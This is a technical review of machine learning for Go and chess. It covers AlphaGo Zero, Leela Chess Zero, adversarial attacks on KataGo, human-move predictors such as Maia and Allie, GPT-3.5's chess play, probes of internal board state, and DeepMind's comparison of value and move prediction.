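The human-trained network predicted more of the professionals' moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Both used tree search, so the result wasn't due to only one side having it. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting game results, but their table, copied above, shows lower errors for the self-taught network.

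The experiment's two training methods differed in more than the source of the moves. The self-taught network learned from 4.9 million games, while the human data that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo came from 160,000. The team also cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth for the human-trained network, to keep it from memorising results. A human-trained player with more games might have lasted longer. Still, the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player, which clearly shows that predicting people accurately is different from playing well.

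The self-taught program discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned to read ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long chains of forced captures in their first lessons.

The accuracy figures do not establish how often professionals choose a worse move. The blogger Gavin argued that professionals do so at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and would choose a different move about half the time. But the figures describe the network alone, and only the full program with its search plays far beyond human level. A different move is also not necessarily a better one, because several moves may win. AlphaGo Zero's reward counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty, so training gave it no reason to prefer the larger margin.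 Gavin concedes that his argument is also weakened by treating the moves of a game as independent.

### What search adds to the network

The AlphaGo Zero team entered the larger network in a separate tournament, both with and without search. The version with search had five seconds per move, while the other played the move with the highest probability.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full program | 5,185 |
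| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the network's rating by 2,130 Elo points. A gap that large would imply that the network alone wins about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although Elo ratings are not reliable for gaps this large.

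Even without search, the network's strength depended on the searches done in training, because its policy had learned for 40 days from the moves they chose. The full program searched again during play, so its rating is a poor guide to how well the network would play alone. AlphaZero's and Leela's networks also play strong chess without search, and researchers have found signs that one of Leela's networks looks ahead internally.

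AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi with almost no changes. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls it the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong.

### Leela Chess Zero since AlphaZero

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose games and networks now supply Stockfish's training data. Their largest recent change is to the network's design. AlphaZero's network was convolutional. Each layer combines information from a square and its neighbours, so information from the far side of the board has to pass through several layers. This suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move.

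*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) describes a design for Leela based on the transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and in each layer any square can draw on information from any other. An added component adjusts the strength of these connections to suit the position on the board. In one example with a white rook on c1, the added component emphasised the squares a rook's move away, and the transformer's ordinary mechanism emphasised important pieces. Together they picked out a pinned black knight on c5.

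The value output has also changed to give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. AlphaZero's single number could not distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, since both have a value of 0.

Monroe and colleagues trained their strongest network, Leela-CF, on games that Leela had already played against itself in a run from April 2024, which saved the computation needed to generate new ones. The earlier network had searched about 600 positions for each move. Leela-CF learned to predict the results and the search's choices, and it became stronger than the network that had produced the games. This last stage was entirely supervised learning. The same design can also learn to predict human moves from human games. In early experiments, networks trained on a convolutional Leela's games reached almost the same strength as networks trained on a transformer Leela's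 games. The team concludes that the strength of the player that generates the training games matters far more than the type of network it uses.

The team put Leela-CF and an older convolutional network into Leela's search to measure the effect on the whole engine, then played them against each other in 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF was ahead by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points. At the shortest time limit, it won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo points between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of work. The two Leela networks have almost the same number of weights, but the new one needs about 40% less calculation per position, so some of its advantage may come from searching more positions in the same time.

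Earlier networks of the same design had already helped Leela win three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship. One was a 32-engine knockout cup, where Leela beat Stockfish in the final. Stockfish has kept the championship's main title throughout, so Leela is a close rival but has not overtaken it.

### When learned values are wrong

A program that estimates its winning chances well when playing itself may estimate them badly against another opponent. The clearest evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero's method with some additions. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will play as AlphaZero would, but the adversary's search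 took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy output.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules used to train KataGo, stones left in enemy territory still count until someone captures them. KataGo, playing without search, passed in positions it could have won by first capturing the adversary's stones in its territory, and it lost 99.9% of the games. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could change the result, and trained a new adversary.

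The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to respond. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that level of search. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. The ring attack also works on other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

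Wang and colleagues also mention an independent attack on a private copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games of Go when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 simulations, so the weakness does not come only from KataGo's additions.

KataGo's search favours moves with high estimated winning chances, so when it repeatedly lets a large group die, it must have rated losing moves too highly. More search helped, but even searching ten million positions did not reliably correct the mistake. The most likely explanation is that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups like this one in the same direction throughout the tree, so the errors do not cancel out. In self-play, both sides make the same misjudgement and neither exploits it, so the game results do little to lower the estimates during training.

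KataGo's reward was sound because it came from the true results of its games. But KataGo played those games against copies of itself, and the value of a position depends on how both sides play. The adversary led KataGo into positions that had rarely been tested in self-play.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this fixed the weakness. The researchers adapted their adversary to a version of KataGo from December 2023, which had trained on attack positions, and won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the new attacks. The researchers adapted the adversary again and beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The rings were now larger and more oblong, but still easy for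 a human to handle. Both success rates were lower than against the original KataGo, which suggests that the extra training made successful attacks harder to find but didn't remove the weakness.

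## Maia and GPT-3.5: networks trained to predict human moves

Maia is a set of neural networks that predict the move a person of a given strength will play. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2023, plays chess by continuing the written record of a game. Neither is known to have been trained to win, so among chess programs these two are the closest to a language model that has only learned to predict text. They play like humans, including making human mistakes, yet programs of this kind can beat many of the people whose games they learned from.

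### Predicting players of one strength

Chess websites usually create weaker computer opponents by limiting how far an engine searches, but a weakened engine's mistakes are mostly not the ones people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether limiting the search makes an engine play more like a weaker person. It used positions from Lichess games between players of similar rating and counted how often 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to depths of 1 to 15, chose the move the person had played. The versions matched 33% to 41% of the moves, and all of them agreed with strong players more often than with weak ones. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every player level, although they played far better than the people they were predicting. Versions of Leela from eight stages of its training matched up to 46% of the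 moves, and none predicted players at one level much better than players at the others.

The team then trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games in which both players were in its band. The networks use Leela's design, with a policy output and a value output, but the policy learned to predict people's moves instead of the moves chosen by a search. To pick a move, Maia runs the network once and plays the most probable move.

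Each network was most accurate on players close to its own level. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200s, with 50.8% accuracy, and the 1900 network did best on its own band, with 52.9%. The lowest accuracy for any pairing, 46% for the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, equalled the best result of any engine at any level. Adding a short tree search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Showing the network the last six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because people follow plans that take several moves.

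Maia reproduces typical mistakes because its training counts them as right answers. Suppose most 1100-rated players in some position take a pawn and overlook that this loses a rook. The network learns to give that capture the largest probability, and Maia then plays it. In the 2020 tests, the Maia networks almost always predicted people's serious errors better than the Leela versions did, although good moves were still easier to predict than bad ones. But a mistake that few players make never becomes the most probable move, so Maia doesn't play it.

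### Accuracy from Maia to Maia-3

*Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can predict the moves of both beginners and experts. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presented Allie, a language model whose tokens are chess moves. Allie takes the ratings and all the moves so far as input and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The team started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and continued training on 91 million blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Allie also predicts how long the player will think and when they will resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of the others.

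Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the same design as their network for Leela. Its input is the current position and the seven before it. Including more than seven earlier positions did not help.

| System | Human moves predicted | Reads earlier moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 53.7% | Yes |
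| Allie, without search | 55.7% | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |

All five figures come from Allie's test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022. The Allie team sampled games roughly evenly across rating levels. They left out the first five moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Part of the progress since Maia probably comes from using earlier moves as input. Little of it comes from size, since a version of Maia-3 scored 55.4% with 5 million weights, compared with Allie's 355 million.

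A perfect predictor would also fall well short of 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. If people play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, the best possible predictor always names A and is right 60% of the time. This maximum depends on the games, so results from different test sets are hard to compare. The original Maia's 52.9% comes from its most favourable rating band. In *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a version of Maia-3 with 23 million weights scores 60.1% on blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, but 56.6% on Allie's test set.

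The rule about the clock also hides some human behaviour. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two networks of equal size, only one of which receives the time remaining as input. This information improved accuracy by only 0.73 points overall, but by 2.45 points when the player had very little time left.

Search made Maia less accurate at predicting the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900, but it helps with much stronger players. Allie predicts the moves of players rated above about 2300 better when it searches. Carlson used Stockfish to score Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those scores. The adjustment raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on the blitz games of players rated above 3000, but it reduced prediction loss by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800.

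This is probably because the best players calculate more, so a calculation helps to predict their moves. But the evidence for the very top players comes from only 105 people. Carlson also had to remove bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for violating its terms, which together made at least three quarters of the moves in the unfiltered games rated above 3000. Any undetected engine users would make Stockfish's scores look more useful for predicting human moves than they are.

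### GPT-3.5 and the written record of a game

Players usually record games in a notation called PGN, which begins with a few lines about the players and then lists the moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The web contains many of these records, so a language model trained on web text can play chess if a program gives it the record so far and reads the next move from the model's continuation.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct this way in the week of its release. The game record Carlini supplied listed the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in its first few thousand moves. At that time GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable chat model, could not finish a game against Carlini without making several illegal moves.

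Carlini then tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A player who wants to win should ignore it and develop normally. GPT-3.5 brought out its own king, which is one of the worst replies. People who play the Bongcloud are usually not serious, and their opponents often join in, as Hikaru Nakamura and Carlsen did in a well-known game. GPT-3.5's reply was therefore a good prediction of what the game record would show.

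The model gave another odd reply when an opponent castled on the king's side, which PGN writes as O-O. It continued with "-O", changing the opponent's move to O-O-O, or castling on the queen's side. This happened because the program had left no space after the move and O-O-O was also plausible there.

Carlini's most informative test used chess puzzles, in which the solver must find the winning moves. A program constructed new game records that reached the same positions through legal but absurd moves. The model solved only half as many puzzles with these records as with the real games' records. Carlini suggests that the model may have predicted weak moves because the record looked like a game between weak players, or that it may have lost track of where the pieces were.

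Ruoss and colleagues measured the model's strength with Carlini's method. The model was rated 1755 against other bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's policy network without search. The bot rating is weak evidence of how the model would do against people, since the largest network Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans, both on Lichess.

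OpenAI tuned GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions after its first stage of training, so it is not a pure predictor either. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues add that its training data may have included many more chess games than Allie's. How much the tuning and the data each contributed to its play is unknown, so researchers have turned to small models whose training they control.

### Board state and player skill inside small models

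For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games. Each model read PGN one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. Neither was given the rules, a board or player ratings. The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth move, so the model was not copying whole games.

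Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the models kept track of the board. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. It is too simple to reconstruct a chess position from a list of moves, so if it can predict the position from those numbers, the network has already done most of the computation needed to reconstruct it.

The best probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in games the larger model had not seen. Probes on a network with random weights reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy to guess. Other probes classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model had therefore learned to estimate the players' strength, which helps predict their next move.

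A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also edited the numbers inside the network. In each test, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and removed it from the model's internal board, while leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. It also blurred the model's record of some other pieces.

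Karvonen similarly changed the model's estimate of skill, by adding or subtracting the average difference between its internal numbers in strong players' games and in weak players' games. The table shows how often the larger model then beat Stockfish on its lowest setting.

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
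| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The results after random moves support Carlini's first explanation, that a strange opening makes the model predict weak play. Raising the skill estimate recovers much of the loss but not all of it, so losing track of the pieces may also contribute.

Later work gives reasons for caution about the internal board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess language models and tested them against an adversary, a program that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. All 24 models eventually made illegal moves. For a model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, the adversary succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Failure rates also varied greatly with the training data. Against random moves, a next-token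 model trained on 16 million Lichess games made illegal moves 11% of the time, while one trained on 500,000 high-quality games did so 82% of the time.

Another adversary chose the moves that caused the largest errors in the board a probe read from the model. If the model relied on this internal board to choose moves, those errors should have led to many illegal replies. Against the same model trained on random games, this adversary succeeded only 54% of the time, less often than the random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board a probe reads has no causal role in the next move. However, their probes read only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's were most accurate in the middle and later layers. Karvonen's edits are still good evidence that his models use an internal board, but a high probe score alone does not show that a model uses one.

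### Knowledge that a predictor does not use

A network that predicts weak players' moves might play badly because it fails to detect threats, or because it detects them and predicts that the player will miss them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Maia-2, which takes player ratings as inputs and uses the same weights for all of them. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders when given low ratings and finds the best move when given high ones.

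The team trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and changing the rating barely affected their accuracy. The team then retrained only the network's output layer, which holds about 8% of the weights and turns the internal numbers into probabilities for moves. On new positions with ratings below 1200, the network then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%.

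The output layer can only combine numbers the rest of the network has computed, so much of the information needed for the best move was present even at the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues also strengthened internal features related to the concepts without retraining, which raised the share to 42.7%.

These experiments cover only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest rating, and each retrained layer worked best on the concept it was trained on. Within those limits, they show that a model trained to predict human moves can play much worse than its internal information would allow. It learns to play this way because predicting a weak player's move correctly often means choosing a mistake.

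### Why a predictor can outplay its teachers

A predictor can also play better than the people it learned from. Suppose four players of equal strength face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, different for each player. In their combined games, the good move appears 40% of the time and each mistake 15%. A network that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most probable move will play the good move every time.

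If all four share the same mistake and make it in 60% of their games, the network makes it every time. Picking the most probable move removes mistakes scattered among many alternatives, but it makes the mistakes that most people share more frequent.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a theory. They use "transcendence" for cases where a model scores better than the best of the people who produced its data. In their simplest setting, every position is equally likely to come from any of k players, so a perfect predictor learns the average of their policies:

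p(a) = (p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₖ(a)) / k

If the model samples its moves from p, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. Lowering the temperature removes this limit because it shifts probability towards the most common moves, much like a majority vote. The team proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always playing the most common move would score higher than the best player.

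To test the theory, the team trained three language models of about 50 million weights each on Lichess games from 2023. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and the result of each game, but no ratings. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

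At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed the ratings of the players it was trained on.

The team also examined 100 games by the model limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also improved the model's winning chances by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. A few positions accounted for much of this gain, which is consistent with the model avoiding occasional blunders.

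Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in players' moves. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves than the groups with lower rating limits. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a 1500-rated player's errors are more systematic. The measurements fit this explanation, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

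The ratings should also be compared with some care, because the team rated the models against Stockfish, and Stockfish against Maia bots, while the limits of 1000 and 1300 are ratings that people earned mostly against other people. The network with ratings of 2299 and 2895 shows how far such scales can differ. The effect of temperature does not have this problem, because each model faced the same opponents at every setting.

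The theory assumes that every player has faced every position, but most chess positions after the opening are unique. The models must therefore combine what players did in similar positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert.

Allie's games against people on Lichess give a separate measure of the effect. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled moves and at 2260 when it always took the most probable one. Both versions were predicting the moves of players rated about 2500 but performed well below that level. When Allie used tree search, with more simulations in positions where people think longer, it performed at 2528. The search relied on value estimates that Allie had learned only from the results of human games.

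Two later studies show how much playing strength depends on the training data. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess language model that people can steer with written descriptions of style. Trained only by prediction, before any steering, the model scored 72% in 200 games against Karvonen's larger model and 89% against the *Transcendence* model limited to 1500. The second result is unsurprising, since the *Transcendence* model's training data contained no games by strong players.

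In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues used invented facts instead of chess so that they could control what each simulated expert knew. They gave each expert some correct facts and some random errors, then trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. This worked because about 20 experts gave the true answer to each question, while the others' errors were independent and so were spread over many wrong answers.

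People often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to do better than its sources, neither of which requires the majority to be right about everything. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn law mainly from lawyers and medicine mainly from doctors. It may also combine facts that no single expert knows all of. Both methods probably matter more for general text than for chess, where everyone plays the same game.

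### Values under human play and under best play

Predicting human moves also makes it possible to estimate how well a move will work for the person who plays it. Stockfish's evaluation assumes strong play by both sides after the move. But a person who follows Stockfish's advice once must then continue alone, and the best move may lead to a position they cannot handle.

Suppose move X wins by force, but the player must then find three difficult moves in a row and loses if they miss any of them. With best play, X scores 100%. If players of a certain rating find each difficult move 60% of the time, X wins only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of their games. These players would do better with a quiet move that leads to an even game, which scores 50% at any level of play.

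Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested this difference in a study published in April. They trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with players rated from 400 to 2800. It learned to predict both the human move and the result of the game at any given rating. If an assistant may replace one move in a game, the expected gain is

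gain = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where both values assume that people of the same rating play the rest of the game. In the example with moves A, B and C, the position is worth 49.4% when people choose for themselves, and B wins 55% of the time. Recommending B would therefore gain 5.6 percentage points.

The team first compared two assistants in simulations. One recommended Stockfish's move, and the other recommended the move with the highest value under human play. They took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, made the recommended move, and had the network play out each game 64 times as people of that rating would. The advice based on human play won over 2 percentage points more often at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points more often at 2400. The gap was smaller at higher ratings because strong players follow up Stockfish's moves better.

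When the assistant could make several moves in a game, whether values under human play worked better than Stockfish's advice depended on how often it stepped in. For players rated 800, values under human play gave better results even when the assistant chose up to half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's advice was better once the assistant chose more than about 5%. As the assistant makes more moves, the rest of the game resembles human play less, and values based on human play become less accurate.

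These simulations somewhat favour the human-play advice, because the same network recommended the moves and played out the games. The team therefore ran an experiment in which 20 people from chess clubs played 600 games. Each game started after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the human-play method or by a human player. The participant then played on alone in a blitz game against the network.

The team selected 100 positions in which it expected the human-play advice to be at least 20 percentage points better than both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play, because detecting such small differences in typical positions would have required tens of thousands of games. Below a rating of 2000, the human-play advice led to significantly better results than either alternative. At the lowest level, it beat Stockfish's moves by more than 35 points. Among the strongest participants, rated up to 2400,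 the two kinds of advice did equally well, although the network had predicted a gap of 20 points there too.

The size of these gains applies only to the selected positions, and the opponent was still the network rather than a person. But how well each recommendation worked depended on the participants' own play, and for most of them the strongest engine's move did not give them the best chance of winning.

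## Google DeepMind's test of value prediction against move prediction

AlphaZero plays far better than Maia, but they differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from what each network predicts. Ruoss and colleagues isolated this factor by training three networks on Stockfish's labels and changing only the prediction target. One network predicted the value of each move, another the value of the position, and the third the best move. The two that predicted values played much better chess. The reason is harder to determine, because the targets also differ in how much information they give a network and how much computation it does when it plays.

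### What each network learned from

The team took positions from games played on Lichess in February 2023 and had about 530 million after removing duplicates. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion action values. One copy of Stockfish would have needed more than 24 years to do this. The team converted Stockfish's scores to winning percentages with Lichess's formula and took the move with the highest percentage as the best move.

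Suppose Stockfish gives moves A, B and C winning chances of 48%, 55% and 41%. The action-value network learns from three examples, one for each move. The position-value network learns one number, close to 55%, because Stockfish scores the position as if the player will choose B. The move predictor learns only that B is best. If C lost the game at once, its action value would drop to almost 0%, but the move predictor's label would still be B.

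### Three rules for choosing a move

The value networks give a probability to each range of winning percentages, and a program averages these into a single estimate:

Q(s,a) = Σ z × P(z | s,a)

Here z is the percentage that a range stands for, and the sum runs over all the ranges. The estimate for a position, V(s), works the same way. The rules for choosing a move are then:

- action values: move = argmax over a of Q(s,a)
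- position values: move = argmin over a of V(s′), where s′ is the position after move a
- move prediction: move = argmax over a of P(a | s)

"Argmax" picks the move with the largest number, and "argmin" picks the move with the smallest. In the example, the opponent's winning chances are 52% after A, 45% after B and 59% after C, so a program using argmin plays B.

The position-value rule also needs a program that applies the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move, which amounts to a search one move deep.

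### The results

In the main comparison, the team trained small networks, with 9 million weights each, on positions from 1 million games. One position supplies about 30 action values but only one position value and one best move, so the team also ran a second comparison in which each network learned from 40 million examples. In both comparisons, each network played 200 games against each of the others, and the team set the move predictor's rating to 0.

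| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The puzzle and move percentages come from the networks trained on the same games. With equal numbers of examples, the two value networks were only 12 points apart, well within the margin of error. The action-value network's lead when both were trained on the same games therefore came from having about 30 times as many examples. The move predictor was still about 250 points behind with equal numbers of examples, so it would be expected to score roughly 20% against either value network.

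This was not because Stockfish spent too little computation on the best-move labels. It had to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, so each label took about 30 times as much computation as a position value.

### Why the move predictor was weaker

The position-value network chose Stockfish's move only slightly more often than the move predictor did, yet it was 257 points stronger. Much of the difference probably comes from the moves the networks play when they miss the best one. The team also compared each network's ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The move predictor scored 0.12, the position-value network 0.22 and the action-value network 0.26.

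Training does little to teach the move predictor how to rank the other moves, because its loss depends only on the probability it gives the best move. If the best move wins 55% of the time, putting the remaining probability on a move that wins 54% gives the same loss as putting it on one that loses the queen. Ruoss and colleagues give this missing information as their main explanation for the gap between the two predictors. They suspect that training the move predictor on Stockfish's full distribution over moves, instead of only its first choice, would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

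The move predictor also used much less computation when it played. It ran its network once to choose a move, while the other predictors evaluated each legal move separately. The experiment can't show how much of the 250 points comes from this difference.

The order also depends on the amount of data. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same three kinds of predictor on 100,000 games. Their move predictor was 389 Elo points stronger than their position-value network, although the action-value network was still the strongest. This may be because a position-value network trained on little data makes large errors, and a program that picks the best of 30 estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

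DeepMind compared the three targets only in small networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a move predictor with 270 million weights, the size of DeepMind's largest action-value network, trained on nearly all of DeepMind's best-move labels. It reached a rating of only about 1550 on Lichess in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. It also solved 59% of ordinary puzzles, a smaller share than DeepMind's much smaller move predictor solved in DeepMind's own test. Differences in training or in the puzzles probably matter too, so the rating is not good evidence of what a large move predictor can achieve.

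All three of DeepMind's networks trained on examples that Stockfish had labelled beforehand. The move predictor learned to copy Stockfish's moves, so its weakness, unlike Maia's, did not come from copying human mistakes. The experiment shows that, with these labels and small networks, predicting values leads to stronger play than predicting the best move. None of the networks learned from reward, so the experiment does not measure what reward training adds.

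### Ratings with and without search

The team trained its larger networks only on action values, using all 10 million games. It then ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each in three forms. The policy-only form plays the move with the highest probability, the value-only form tries each legal move and compares the resulting positions, and the full form searches with 400 simulations.

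| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's action-value network, 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind's action-value network, 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind's action-value network, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
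| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation explains little of this success. In games, the network was 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with search and 412 points weaker than Stockfish at the setting that produced its labels. The other Stockfish setting uses about the same total time but is 224 points stronger, because Stockfish can give more of that time to promising moves.

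AlphaZero played 215 points better when it chose moves by value instead of policy, and Leela played 126 points better. Their policies had learned from the full distribution of visits in a search, which is close to what DeepMind's team suggested. Leela's gap is about half the one in DeepMind's equal-examples test, which fits the team's suspicion, but AlphaZero's gap is nearly as large as DeepMind's. The comparison is indirect because these networks also learned values from the results of games instead of from Stockfish.

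Leela-CF, a newer Leela network, provides similar evidence. Monroe and colleagues rated it at 2374 when it played from its policy and 2466 when it played from its values, on a scale that keeps DeepMind's largest network at 2299. A network that predicts the moves a search prefers can therefore outplay a larger one that predicts action values, with about a fiftieth of the computation per move. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) had reported a similar result on difficult puzzles. This shows that a move predictor's strength depends greatly on which moves it learns to predict. It does not show that policies are better training targets, because Leela's design is also better suited to chess and its training data came from a stronger process.

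DeepMind's paper describes the Leela network in its tournament as convolutional, but it was a transformer, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

### Playing people and playing bots

On Lichess, the largest network was rated 2895 against people, almost 600 points higher than against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People usually resign lost games, while bots play on and may be saved by the network's later mistakes. The two ratings may not be fully comparable, because people and bots rarely play each other. Bots also punish the network's occasional tactical errors more reliably than people do.

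Strong players who examined the network's games found its style aggressive. It often gave up pieces for a long-term attack, even in positions where Stockfish rated the sacrifice as unsound, and people struggled to find the refutations. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. One of the players found it more enjoyable to play against than a normal engine.

The DeepMind team called this level of play "grandmaster". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because such labels are based on fast online games and nobody has tested these networks against people at slow tournament time controls. A slow game would also favour the human, who can use the extra time to calculate, while the network does the same amount of computation for each move.

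The smallest network was much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game. Its rating fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539. Its ability to value moves did not carry over well to positions unlike those in its training data.

### Too many winning moves

The action-value network sometimes failed to finish games in which it had a winning position. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The DeepMind team recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took two moves or twenty. The highest of the network's 128 ranges also covers everything above about 99.2%. In an overwhelming position, several moves can fall in that range, and the network then has almost no basis for choosing among them.

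In one game the 9-million-weight network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. Both lines win, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it could switch to a different winning plan, and then another. Each extra move is another chance to blunder, and some games like this ended in draws or losses.

The network had to play the rest of the game itself, so a move that Stockfish labelled 100% could be worth less if the network's later moves didn't follow a consistent plan. The best-move labels had a related flaw, because the team picked one arbitrarily when several moves tied at 100%.

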